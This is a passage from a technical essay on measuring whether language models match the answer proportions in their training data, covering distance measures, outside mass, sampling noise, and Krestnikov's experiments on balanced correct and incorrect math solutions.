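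Finally, researchers could score the model on its training inputs. A fully fine-tuned model can memorise these, so its competence on them can get close to 100%, and mass then equals task share. This works only for words that appear in the data with both kinds of answer. A model that has memorised one answer per word will put half of its mass on each task because the training data is balanced, whatever it would do with a new word. Prompt-tuned models never memorised their training sets completely, so the competence problem would remain for them. An even split on memorised words also wouldn't rule out a preference on new ones, where the model has to generalise.

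### Why pronouns are a cleaner test

Translating the Finnish pronoun "hän" avoids most of these problems. Competence is close to 100% for both "he" and "she", because a translation model can use either correctly in a simple sentence. Little probability falls outside these two answers, apart from translations that use "they" or avoid the pronoun. If such a model gives "he" 62% of its probability after training on balanced data, an inability to produce "she" can't explain the gap.

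The pronoun case is a clean test of preference because both answers are easy to produce. Having only two possible answers would not be enough. In Si and colleagues' experiments, the model also had just two labels to choose from, so its agreement with the two rules always added up to 100%. But suppose a model tries to use each rule half of the time, and judges sentiment correctly in 95% of cases and topic in 75%. When it misjudges the topic of a test review, it gives the label that the sentiment rule would give. Overall, its answers agree with the sentiment rule 60% of the time (half of 95% plus half of 25%), although it has no preference between the rules.

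For the same reason, a pronoun test can't show whether models prefer *easier* tasks. A model trained only to write "he" and one trained only to write "she" would both be almost perfect, so neither task would be easier. A lean towards "he" would be evidence of a preference left over from pretraining, which is what worried Li and colleagues. But we can't predict how a pronoun test would turn out from their results on words and facts, because those results could be due to a lack of competence, which wouldn't affect the choice between two familiar pronouns.

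### What users see in either case

Whichever explanation is right, people who use the model get fewer correct answers from the harder task. In 1,000 samples, each hypothetical model produces about 130 acceptable antonyms and 80 acceptable entailments, although the training data contained equal numbers of each.

The two explanations call for different responses from a developer. Getting the biased model to attempt both tasks equally often would give 105 acceptable answers of each kind, with no loss in total. The even-handed model already attempts them equally often, so to produce the same number of correct answers from each task, it would have to attempt entailments about 62% of the time. That would yield roughly 99 of each and slightly more errors overall. To do better, the model would have to learn more entailments.

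## How to measure whether the distributions match

After training on equal numbers of antonyms and entailments, T5-base put 13% of its probability on antonyms, 8% on entailments and 79% on strings from neither list. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between the model's distribution and the data's is 0.12, 0.395 or 0.79, depending on how the evaluator treats the 79%. The evaluator also has to choose how to obtain the probabilities and which distance measure to use. The 13% and 8% are averages over many words, but treating them as one model's probabilities for a single word makes these choices simpler to work through.

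### Scoring a list or drawing samples

Li and colleagues scored each answer on a fixed list by the probability the model gave it. This gives exact figures, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and counts a good answer as wrong if it isn't on the list. The calculation also has to include the probability that the model stops after the answer's last token. Otherwise the figure for "big" would include "big-hearted" and every other answer that starts with "big", and the probabilities of different answers could add up to more than 1.

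Alternatively, the evaluator can draw many answers from the model, group those with the same meaning, and count them. This works for any model that produces text, and it picks up good answers that nobody thought to list. But the counts are noisy, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The evaluator also has to sample from the model's full distribution at temperature 1. Lower temperatures exaggerate any preference, and top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, can remove rare answers.

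The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people things like "Besides books, name something people read". Jo first measured the probability that a small Llama model assigned to the survey's answers, and the total was close to zero on almost every question. Jo then had the model generate 100 answers per question and grouped similar ones, such as "umbrella" and "parasol". These included at least one of the survey's answers for about 70% of the questions. The results can both be true, because an answer may appear in a different wording or only once in 100 draws, but the first alone would suggest that the model knew almost none of the answers.

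A model's own description of a distribution is poor evidence of how it samples. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, for one flip. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. Yet for five of the six kinds of distribution they tested, it correctly stated the type and parameters at least 90% of the time.

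### What to do with outside mass

*Outside mass* is the probability that a model gives to strings that are not on the list. Its effect is easiest to see with *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If $q_i$ is the share of answer $i$ in the data and $p_i$ is its probability in the model, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

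This is the amount of probability that would have to move from some answers to others to make the distributions identical.

One option is to count outside mass as a third outcome. Its target is zero, because every answer in the training data is on one of the lists:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.13 - 0.5| + |0.08 - 0.5| + |0.79 - 0|\right) = 0.79$$

This version of total variation measures how far the model is from giving only listed answers, in equal proportions. It equals the outside mass whenever every listed answer gets less than its target, however the model splits the remaining probability among the listed answers. A model with 10.5% on each task would also score 0.79, and so would a model with 21% on antonyms and nothing on entailments. This version therefore can't detect a preference for either task in a model as inaccurate as T5-base.

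Another option is to rescale the two shares so that they add up to 1. This gives the 62/38 split from earlier, which is a distance of 0.12 from an even split. This distance measures how uneven the acceptable answers are but ignores how rare they are, so a model with 0.13% on antonyms and 0.08% on entailments would get the same 0.12. It also doesn't show whether the model prefers antonyms or is just worse at entailments.

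Finally, an evaluator might drop the outside mass without rescaling:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.13 - 0.5| + |0.08 - 0.5|\right) = 0.395$$

This result has no useful interpretation. The two remaining probabilities add up to 0.21 rather than 1, so they aren't a distribution, and the result is just half the probability outside those two answers. Jo ran into this problem with the survey answers, where the untrained model gave the answers almost no probability and its distance came out at about 0.5. Jo notes that total variation isn't really appropriate there. In the reading question, 43 of the 100 people answered "newspapers". A model that always gave that answer would score 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 for a model that produced only gibberish.

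It is better to report the outside mass and the distance over valid answers as two separate numbers. Arabi and colleagues exclude invalid answers when they evaluate a model, and report the rate of invalid answers separately. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the rate of valid answers separate from the distance. For T5-base, the outside mass would be 79% and the distance over the remaining answers would be 0.12.

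### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance

*KL divergence* is the amount by which the model's average cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible loss:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In the example it is 1.59 nats. If $o$ is the outside mass and $r$ is the model's distribution after rescaling, KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln(1 - o) + D(q \,\|\, r)$$

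The first part is the 1.56 nats from the outside mass, and the second is the 0.03 nats from the uneven split, as before. Total variation doesn't separate in this way.

| Treatment of outside mass | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | What the total variation measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third outcome with target 0 | 0.79 | 1.59 | Distance from giving only listed answers, evenly |
| Left out, shares rescaled | 0.12 | 0.03 | Unevenness among listed answers |
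| Left out, shares not rescaled | 0.395 | 1.59 | Half the outside mass, in this example |

The disadvantage of KL divergence is that it becomes infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to an answer that occurs in the data. The zero may come from the measurement, either because none of the evaluator's samples contained the answer or because the provider reports only the most probable tokens. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) prefer total variation partly because it always stays between 0 and 1. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is infinite because the model gives 79% of its probability to strings that never occur in the data.

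Neither measure takes into account that some wrong answers are closer than others. On a rating scale, this loses information. One survey question that Jo used asks how much priority the US government should give to education spending. Of the people surveyed, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% chose the next level down, 8.2% chose "a lower priority" and 3.9% said the government should not do it. Suppose a model matches these figures except that it moves 10 percentage points from the first option to another. Total variation is 0.10 whether the points go to the second option or the last. *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the probability by how far it has to move, so it is 0.10 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. For $K$ options spaced one unit apart,

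$$W_1(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| \sum_{i \le k} (p_i - q_i) \right|$$

Baldelli and colleagues use the same distance to evaluate models that generate random numbers. They draw 1,000 numbers, sort them, and compare each with the number expected at that rank in the target distribution. They then divide the average difference by the width of the middle 90% of the target, so that results for wide and narrow distributions are comparable.

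Comparing average ratings is not enough to show that two distributions match. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, on questions with a scale from 0 to 4. On 190 of them, Jev's average rating was within 0.2 points of the correct average, but its total variation distance from the correct distribution still averaged 0.32.

Wasserstein distance adds no information here because antonyms and entailments have no order. If an evaluator placed the two tasks one unit apart, the distance would equal total variation, and strings on neither list would have no position.

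### Averaging over words and pairs

None of the three distances shows which task a model favours. Suppose a model splits its answers 62/38, favouring the easier task in half of the pairs and the harder task in the other half. The average distance is 0.12, although the model has no overall tendency. To test whether models favour easier tasks, evaluators also need the signed difference, which is the easier task's share minus its target. In the worked example it is +0.12.

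Averaging the probabilities before computing the distance, as in the figures Li and colleagues published, causes the opposite problem. A model that gives only antonyms for half the words and only entailments for the other half would score zero, even though the distance for each word is 0.5.

### Sampling noise

A fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 flips. In the same way, samples from a model that matches its data perfectly will be some distance from the target. For $n$ draws and $k$ equally likely answers, the expected total variation distance is roughly

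$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{2\pi n}}$$

provided that each answer is likely to come up more than a few times. With two answers and 100 draws, this is 0.04. With ten answers it is 0.12, which is as large as the skew in the worked example. Increasing the number of draws to 1,000 lowers the two figures to 0.013 and 0.038.

A measured distance is therefore hard to interpret without the *frequency-matching null*, the score a model would get if it reproduced the training proportions exactly. The null is zero when the distance is computed from exact probabilities. When the distance is estimated from samples, the null is the noise floor above, and scores vary around it. For example, a model with exact 50/50 probabilities will split 100 draws 60/40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time.

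Arabi and colleagues subtract the floor from the measured distance and call the result "excess TV". This makes targets with different numbers of answers easier to compare, and a perfect model scores zero on average. But excess TV underestimates larger mismatches. If a model's true split is 62/38, the measured distance over 100 draws averages 0.12, which matches the true distance because sampling errors in the two directions almost cancel. Subtracting the floor of 0.04 leaves 0.08, a third too low. Reporting the measured distance and the floor side by side avoids this.

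The noise is worse when many draws are on neither list. If 79% are, 100 draws give only about 21 usable answers, and the floor for the rescaled split rises to about 0.09. Lowering it to 0.01 would take about 1,600 usable answers, or about 7,600 draws. For a model like T5-base, computing the probabilities of the listed answers directly is far more efficient.

The training set can also be a noisy sample. In the random subsets of 32 examples, each task's share is on average about 0.07 away from one half. The right target is the proportions in the model's own training subset, such as 56% antonyms for a subset with 18 antonyms and 14 entailments.

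Even probabilities read directly from a model can vary slightly between requests, because providers process requests in batches whose contents affect the arithmetic. Price and colleagues measured this variation by comparing a model with an independent copy of itself, and called the estimated distance between the two the "self-noise floor". This distance shrank as they averaged over more repeated requests, while the distance between two systems that differed levelled off at a positive value.

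### One answer in several forms

Models can express the same answer in several ways, and a list of options usually contains only one of them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave the example of "computer" and "PC" in *Surface Form Competition*. If a multiple-choice question offers only "computer", any probability the model assigns to "PC" isn't counted, and a wrong option can score higher. They proposed dividing each option's probability by how likely that option is in general. This may help to choose an answer, but the scores can exceed 1, so evaluators can't compare them with an answer distribution.

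Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much damage the missing forms can do. At worst, all of the outside mass consists of other ways to write the second-ranked option. So if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the top two options and $o$ is the outside mass, other forms cannot change which option comes first when

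$$o < p_1 - p_2$$

In their example, a model has to name something a person could submerge themselves in. It assigns a probability of 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for the word and its synonyms would be only 0.45.

T5-base fails this test by a wide margin, because the outside mass is 0.79 and antonyms lead entailments by 0.05. If slightly more than 6% of the outside mass were valid entailments missing from the list, or listed entailments in another form, entailments would have the higher total. This is a worst case, since antonyms could be missing from the list too. But the direction of the gap depends on the list being about equally complete for both tasks, which nobody has checked.

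Wiegreffe and colleagues also reduced outside mass in multiple-choice tests by labelling the options with letters in the prompt and giving one worked example. All six of their models then put nearly 100% of their probability on the options, but two of the older models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, became substantially less accurate. They had learned from the prompt what an answer should look like, but it had not helped them choose the right one. Listing the options would also change what a task-pair experiment measures, because a model that sees "small" and "big" in the prompt no longer has to come up with either word itself.

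### Even support for correct options

The November 2026 benchmark MMDM (Massive Multitask Decision Making) shows how a model can spread its probability quite evenly over the correct answers without distinguishing them from the incorrect ones. Shen and colleagues used it to test 28 models that take a list of options and return a probability for each. Some questions have several correct options, and the input doesn't specify how many.

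For these questions, the benchmark scores two properties separately. *Balance* measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the $N$ correct options. If their probabilities are $c_1, \dots, c_N$, with average $\bar{c}$, balance is the square of the average divided by the average of the squares:

$$B = \frac{\bar{c}^{\,2}}{\left(c_1^2 + \dots + c_N^2\right)/N}$$

It is 1 if they all get the same probability and $1/N$ if one of them gets everything. *Separation* measures how far the correct options stand above $w$, the probability of the strongest incorrect option. It is the average of one score per correct option:

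$$S = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_N}{N}, \qquad s_j = \frac{\max(0,\, c_j - w)}{w + \max(\bar{c},\, c_j)}$$

Including the average $\bar{c}$ prevents an option with negligible probability from earning full credit. A correct option adds nothing to the score unless it is more probable than every incorrect option.

On the 284 questions that all 28 models could answer in a single request, the median model had a balance of 0.862 and a separation of only 0.113. The median model ranked just 37.8% of the correct options above the strongest incorrect one.

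The balance figure of 0.862 is less impressive than it looks, because with two correct options it corresponds to a 70/30 split. T5-base's 13% and 8% would score 0.946. High balance can also mean that a model can't tell the options apart, since a program that gave every option the same probability would have a perfect balance of 1 and a separation of 0. Jev came close to this on logic puzzles whose options refer to one another, with a balance of 0.973 and a separation of 0.023. These puzzles make up 214 of the 284 questions, so they largely determine the medians.

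MMDM's target also differs from the one in a task-pair experiment. Its correct options should get equal probability because they are equally valid, whatever their proportions in the models' training data, so MMDM can't show whether a model reproduces its data. Separation also can't replace outside mass, because it depends only on the strongest wrong option and would barely reflect a large mass spread over thousands of wrong strings. But the two scores, like the two numbers for T5-base, distinguish how evenly a model treats acceptable answers from how well it avoids the others.

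### A procedure for a sound test

An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities could test a task pair as follows:

1. Choose tasks with similar numbers of acceptable answers per input. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that a distribution is harder to learn when it covers more answers.
2. Take the target proportions from the examples that the model actually saw, and choose test inputs for which both kinds of answer are equally likely given those examples.
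3. List the acceptable answers in all their usual forms, and compute the probability of each, including the probability of stopping.
4. Draw a few hundred answers at temperature 1 and read the ones that are not on the list. Add any that are acceptable, using the same standard for both tasks, and compute the totals again.
5. For each input, record the outside mass, the total variation distance after rescaling, and the easier task's share minus its target. Average each of these over inputs, and report how much they vary.
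6. Compute the same scores for the frequency-matching null. If the shares come from samples, simulate the null with the number of usable answers, not the number of draws.
7. Measure the model's competence at each task, for example with a second model trained on labelled examples, to tell a preference from a lack of knowledge.

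## Models trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions

The T5-base result is hard to interpret, partly because the model already had preferences from pretraining and partly because WordNet's lists of acceptable answers may be incomplete. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, avoided both problems by training small transformers from scratch on program-generated mathematics problems. Half of the solutions are correct and half are wrong. The program also generates the errors, so Krestnikov can list every possible wrong answer.

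The paper first appeared in March 2026 and has changed a lot since then. The current version is titled *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* and uses a new main score. The old score made models appear to prefer correct answers even when they only matched their training data.

### Random errors and a consistent false rule

The program writes step-by-step solutions to problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The main dataset has 5,000 problems, and each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Nothing in the problem shows which kind of solution will follow. This makes the dataset balanced for the task pair of solving a problem correctly and solving it wrongly.

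One version of the dataset has random errors. For example, the correct answer to "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15, and a slip in the last step might turn it into 2x + 11. The incorrect solution to another problem of the same type would contain a different slip. In a second version, the incorrect solutions to all problems of a given type make the same error. The false rule for expanding brackets multiplies only the first term, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is always 2x + 5.

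A model can learn the false rule and apply it to a new problem, just as it can the correct one. When the program instead picks each error at random, the model can't predict which error will appear in a new problem.

### How a correct answer can win without being preferred

The first version of the paper relied on *pair accuracy*, the percentage of problems for which the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a paired wrong one. Models with 3.5 million parameters scored 83.1% with random errors and 47.2% with the consistent false rule. Krestnikov concluded that models favour correct solutions when the errors have no pattern.

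The trouble is that a random error can take many forms. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely errors for a problem. A model that matches the data perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and has to divide the other 0.5 among all the errors:

$$p(\text{correct}) = 0.5, \qquad p(\text{each error}) = \frac{0.5}{N}$$

When the incorrect answers are split among two or more possible errors, the correct answer is always more probable than any one of them. This *mass-splitting* problem would give the model a pair accuracy of 100%, even though it answers incorrectly half of the time.

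Measuring probabilities instead of counting wins doesn't solve it. Suppose the evaluator divides the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of the correct answer and one error. For the same perfectly matched model, this single-error score is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5/N} = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

| Possible errors | Probability of each error | Pair accuracy | Single-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
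| 1 | 50% | 50% (ties) | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 90.9% |

The correct answer can be more common than any single error even when most solutions are incorrect. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among $N$ possible errors, this happens when $N > (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With 20% correct solutions, five possible errors are enough, and with 10% it takes ten. The first version of the paper reported a pair accuracy of 66.7% for models trained on only 10% correct solutions, as evidence that correct answers can overcome a ninefold disadvantage. Problems in that dataset have 5.5 possible errors on average, so the split wouldn't make the correct answer the most common one on a typical problem, but it could on problems with ten or more. Krestnikov no longer treats the result as evidence of a preference.

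Mass splitting has practical effects too, because many systems output the most probable answer. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts by simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as the experts. The model had roughly matched its data, and the high accuracy came from decoding at temperature 0. *Transcendence* (2024), an earlier paper on chess models, proves that sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes as long as they are spread over many different moves.

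Models are more likely to learn errors that agree with each other than random errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained on addition still performed well when up to 80% of their training answers were random. Training on a model's own answers did more damage than training on data with random errors and similar overall accuracy. This is probably because the model's mistakes were concentrated on particular wrong answers, so each of those answers got a larger share of the probability.

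### Adding up every possible error

Krestnikov's new score compares the correct answer with the total for all $N$ errors that the program could have made:

$$\text{aggregate share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\text{error}_i)}$$

A model that reproduces the proportions in its data scores exactly 50%, however many errors there are. It still scores 50% if it has memorised the specific error in each training problem, because it then assigns 50% probability to that error and none to the others. The single-error score has no fixed null on the same problems, because such a model scores 50% if it has memorised the error and up to $N/(N+1)$ if it hasn't.

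For models with 86 million parameters and random errors, the three scores are far apart:

- Pair accuracy is 87.4%.
- The single-error score is 77.6%.
- The aggregate share is 59.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between training runs.

The first two scores overstate the lean towards correct answers by a factor of three to four. The remaining lean is a 59/41 split instead of 50/50. The cross-entropy formula implies that an even split would lower the loss by only about 0.016 nats per solution.

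With the consistent false rule, the aggregate share at 86 million parameters is 48.8%. Each problem has only one possible wrong answer under this rule, so wrong answers can't be split among several alternatives. The correct rules of algebra have no visible advantage over false rules that are just as regular.

Krestnikov found nearly the same results on a second dataset, in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. At 86 million parameters, the aggregate share was 59.4% with random errors and 50.1% with the consistent rule. In the first kind of dataset, models still favoured correct solutions when random errors outnumbered them. The share was 40.9% with two random errors per correct solution, compared with a null of 33.3%, and 31.4% with four, compared with a null of 20%. Each of these two shares comes from only two training runs.

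The aggregate share is a closer measure of task share than the probability masses from the T5-base experiment, because any of the program's possible errors counts as an attempt at a wrong solution, even if it isn't the one in the dataset. Failing to guess the exact error therefore doesn't lower a model's measured share of wrong-solution attempts.

The score remains somewhat ambiguous because it ignores strings that are neither correct nor on the list of errors the program could make. Suppose a model attempts wrong solutions half of the time, and its attempts at correct solutions always succeed, but only 69% of its wrong attempts match a listed error. Its aggregate share of correct solutions would then be 59%, even without any preference for them. Krestnikov considers scores above the null unambiguous, but reporting the share of output that falls in neither group would help check this.

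### Small models and answers of different lengths

Below 86 million parameters, the aggregate share on the main dataset falls well under 50%, although pair accuracy stays high. The last column of the table shows a control, in which Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only and scored them against 18 false answers per problem. A perfect model would score 100%.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Aggregate share, random errors | Aggregate share, correct solutions only |
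|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 93.2% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 99.7% |

The smallest model in the control gave more than a third of the scored probability to false answers that had never occurred in its training data, because it had not learned the mathematics well enough to rule them out. Krestnikov calls this a leak. Each false answer may get very little, but the aggregate share counts them all, so the leak can pull a weak model far below 50%. The 18.6% therefore doesn't show that small models prefer errors. At 86 million parameters, the leak in the control is only 0.3 points.

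Much more stray probability leaks onto the list when the list is long. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which a random name of the same type had replaced the original, with an average of 2,764 possible false versions per paragraph. An 86-million-parameter model trained only on unaltered paragraphs should have scored 100%, but it scored 5.6%. The aggregate share is useful only if the model has learned the material well enough to keep stray probability off the list.

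Answer length can also distort the score. These models read and write one character at a time, so if a model gives each correct character a probability of 98%, every extra character lowers the probability of the whole solution by 2%. A weak model therefore penalises longer solutions, though a perfectly trained one wouldn't. With the consistent false rule, the wrong solutions in the main dataset are on average 0.58 characters shorter than the correct ones, which gives them a slight advantage.

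To correct for this, Krestnikov repeats the measurement on problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length. On the second dataset, the smallest model's share with the consistent rule rises from 47.3% to 49.3%. At 86 million parameters, the shares change little, falling from 59.4% to 58.5% with random errors and from 50.1% to 49.7% with the consistent rule.

The 59.0% on the main dataset comes from problems the models had seen in training. Krestnikov tested new problems in a larger experiment with 500,000 solutions. With random errors and solutions of equal length, the share was 45.5% at 86 million parameters and 48.5% at 202 million. It was clearly above 50% only in models with the more recent Qwen3 design, which scored 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. A GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters scored 51.2%, so the model's design seems to matter as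 well as its size. With the consistent false rule, the share was between 49.4% and 52.4% in all eight models.

### Longer descriptions of the false answers

The original paper offered an explanation based on compression. A model with low cross-entropy loss can encode its training data in few bits, so training should favour whatever has a short description. The correct rules have a short description, while random errors have a long one because each must be listed separately. A single false rule is about as short as the correct one, which would explain why models favour neither.

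If this were right, making the false answers longer to describe should gradually increase the share of correct ones. Krestnikov tested this by giving each type of problem several false rules and choosing one at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose with every added rule, and the first version presented this as support for the theory. The aggregate share of the same 3.5-million-parameter models did not rise at all:

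| False rules per problem type | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

Increasing the number of rules from one to two raised pair accuracy by 31 points and left the share unchanged, which is what mass splitting would produce. The later decline could be leakage, because the sum includes more false answers in each row and these are the smallest models.

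A leak could also hide a real increase, so a second test at 86 million parameters is more informative. Krestnikov lengthened the description of the false rule in four steps, labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64. The single-error score rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but the aggregate shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so the longer descriptions didn't help the correct answers and may have slightly hurt them.

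Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that preference grows gradually with description length. The current version restricts the main finding to models with 86 million parameters, although the second dataset shows a similar preference from 12 million parameters upward. The paper now presents compression only as a possible interpretation of the contrast between random errors and a consistent rule. It had also reported that pair accuracy was higher where a standard compression program could shrink correct solutions more than wrong ones. Krestnikov now points out that adding false rules both makes the text more varied and splits the probability, so pair accuracy and the compression difference rise together whether or not the model has a preference.

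### When the model can predict the false answer

Random errors differ from a consistent rule in description length, and the model also can't predict them. To test whether predictability matters, Krestnikov used multiplication problems in which the false answer is the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers. In the learnable version, one digit that the model can work out from the problem determines which number to add. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and Krestnikov tested them on new problems.

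Learning this pattern substantially reduces a model's training loss. If a model can't predict which of ten false answers will appear, its loss on each wrong solution is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, higher than that of a model that can. Averaged over correct and wrong solutions, the difference is 1.15 nats, about seventy times the reduction from evening out a 59/41 split.

The correct answer's share was about 55% when errors were random and about 43% when the model could learn which false answer to expect. The leak alone can't explain the drop, since models of these sizes scored 96% to 99% when Krestnikov trained them only on correct solutions.

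The size of the drop depends on the comparison, though. The two datasets contain different problems, and their false answers come from different sets. Krestnikov also trained models on versions in which two or three digits determined the table entry. With three digits, the models showed no sign of having learned the pattern, and the correct answer's share returned to about 50%. This version uses the same table of ten numbers, so it is arguably a better control than the random errors. The comparison with it suggests that a model's ability to predict the false answer lowers the share by about 7 points, and that the other 5 points have another cause.

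The 43% is also hard to interpret. If the models had learned the pattern completely and matched the data, the correct answer and the false answer that the pattern predicts would each get 50%. But the correct answer was still the more probable of the two, with a single-error score of about 65%. Together, the two figures suggest that the scored probability was split roughly 43% to the correct answer, 23% to the predicted false answer, and 34% to other false answers.

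Krestnikov therefore warns that the low share may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a preference for the false one. A share of 50% is the right null only for a model that can do the mathematics. For example, a model might attempt the correct answer half of the time and get the multiplication right in 86% of those attempts. If its mistakes match listed false answers, its share is 43% even though it has no preference. The T5-base experiment has the same problem separating preference from competence.

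A model can also learn a rule that its answers don't show. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) had the correct rule in their internal states even when about 80% of the training answers were wrong. Fitting the wrong answers suppressed the rule in the models' output.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of predictability in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Their small transformers read two facts in a row, and either both were true or both had random answers. The first fact therefore shows whether the second will be true, but not which false answer will appear if it isn't. The models first memorised the true facts. Later in training, they also learned to check the first fact against memory and to become less confident about the second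 if the first was false. With equal numbers of true and false sequences and unlimited possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second fact by up to $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A model that matches its data should therefore be certain of the true answer after a true first fact and spread its probability over all the answers after a false one, instead of splitting it evenly between true and false for every input.

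### Whether correct solutions are the easier task

Li and colleagues measure how easy a task is by accuracy on held-out inputs. By this measure, solving problems correctly is easier than reproducing random errors, because even a perfect model could guess the right one of $N$ equally likely errors only $1/N$ of the time. The easier task therefore gets more than half, with a 59% share. Unlike the 62/38 split in T5-base, this share doesn't depend on whether the model finds the particular answer in the data. It also can't be an effect of pretraining, because there was no pretraining.

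However, the harder task here is hard because its answers are unpredictable, whereas entailments follow from the meaning of a word but are hard for T5-base to work out. The experiments with consistent false rules are closer to the entailment case, and most of them gave shares near 50%. Krestnikov wrote these rules to be about as simple as the correct ones, but did not train models on the false rules alone to check that they are equally easy to learn.

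The split was uneven for one consistent false rule. At the first of the four steps in the description-length test, which used a single false rule, the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 63.0% at 12 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. That false rule may have been harder to learn than the correct one. If so, this result would be the paper's best evidence that models favour the easier of two predictable tasks, but nobody has measured the false rule's difficulty.

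Pretraining can give correct answers another advantage, because the model has often learned them already. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts. Some texts gave the true answer and others gave a false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. Each question had only one false answer, so the true answer couldn't benefit from probability being split among several false ones.

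When half of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer to 27–33% of questions, and another 25–35% of their responses were unclear or matched neither answer. At the midpoints of these ranges, about 57% of the responses that matched an answer were true. This preference for true answers is fairly small, given that the models had presumably seen many of these facts throughout their original training. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, and 55–64% of the time when 90% or more were false.

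These figures count responses, so they don't show how the models divided probability between the answers to each question. But they fit with the near-even split that Pham and colleagues found for contradictory facts about fictional people, where the models had no prior reason to favour either answer. The effect of prior knowledge also varied between questions. The models shifted further towards the false answer on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, which Churina and colleagues could not have predicted from familiarity alone.

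## Matching the distribution on training inputs and on new inputs

A model can memorise how often each answer occurred with a training input, but it has to infer the proportions for a new input from similar ones. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models favoured correct solutions on problems they had seen in training, but not on new problems in a larger experiment. Researchers have studied when proportions carry over to new inputs by using data whose true distribution they know exactly.

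### Mislabelled cats

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, as "animal" or "object". They then relabelled each cat as "object" with a probability of 30%, and trained an image classifier until it reproduced every label in the training set, including the wrong ones.

The classifier labelled about 30% of new cats as objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. This happened even though only 3% of all the training labels were wrong and the labels did not identify which animals were cats. Calling every cat an animal would have been the most accurate policy, but the classifier behaved more like a sampler that draws labels in the proportions of its training data.

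Nakkiran and Bansal expect this only for groups that the model can learn to recognise. Suppose a feature $L$ sorts inputs into groups, such as cats, dogs and trucks. To test the feature, one trains a model $g$ of the same kind on $n$ inputs labelled with their groups. The feature is *distinguishable* if $g$ nearly always puts a new input in the right group:

$$\Pr[g(x) = L(x)] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

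Their conjecture is about a model $f$ that has fitted the actual labels $y$ perfectly. For every distinguishable feature, it should give each group the same mix of labels as the data does:

$$(L(x), f(x)) \approx_\varepsilon (L(x), y)$$

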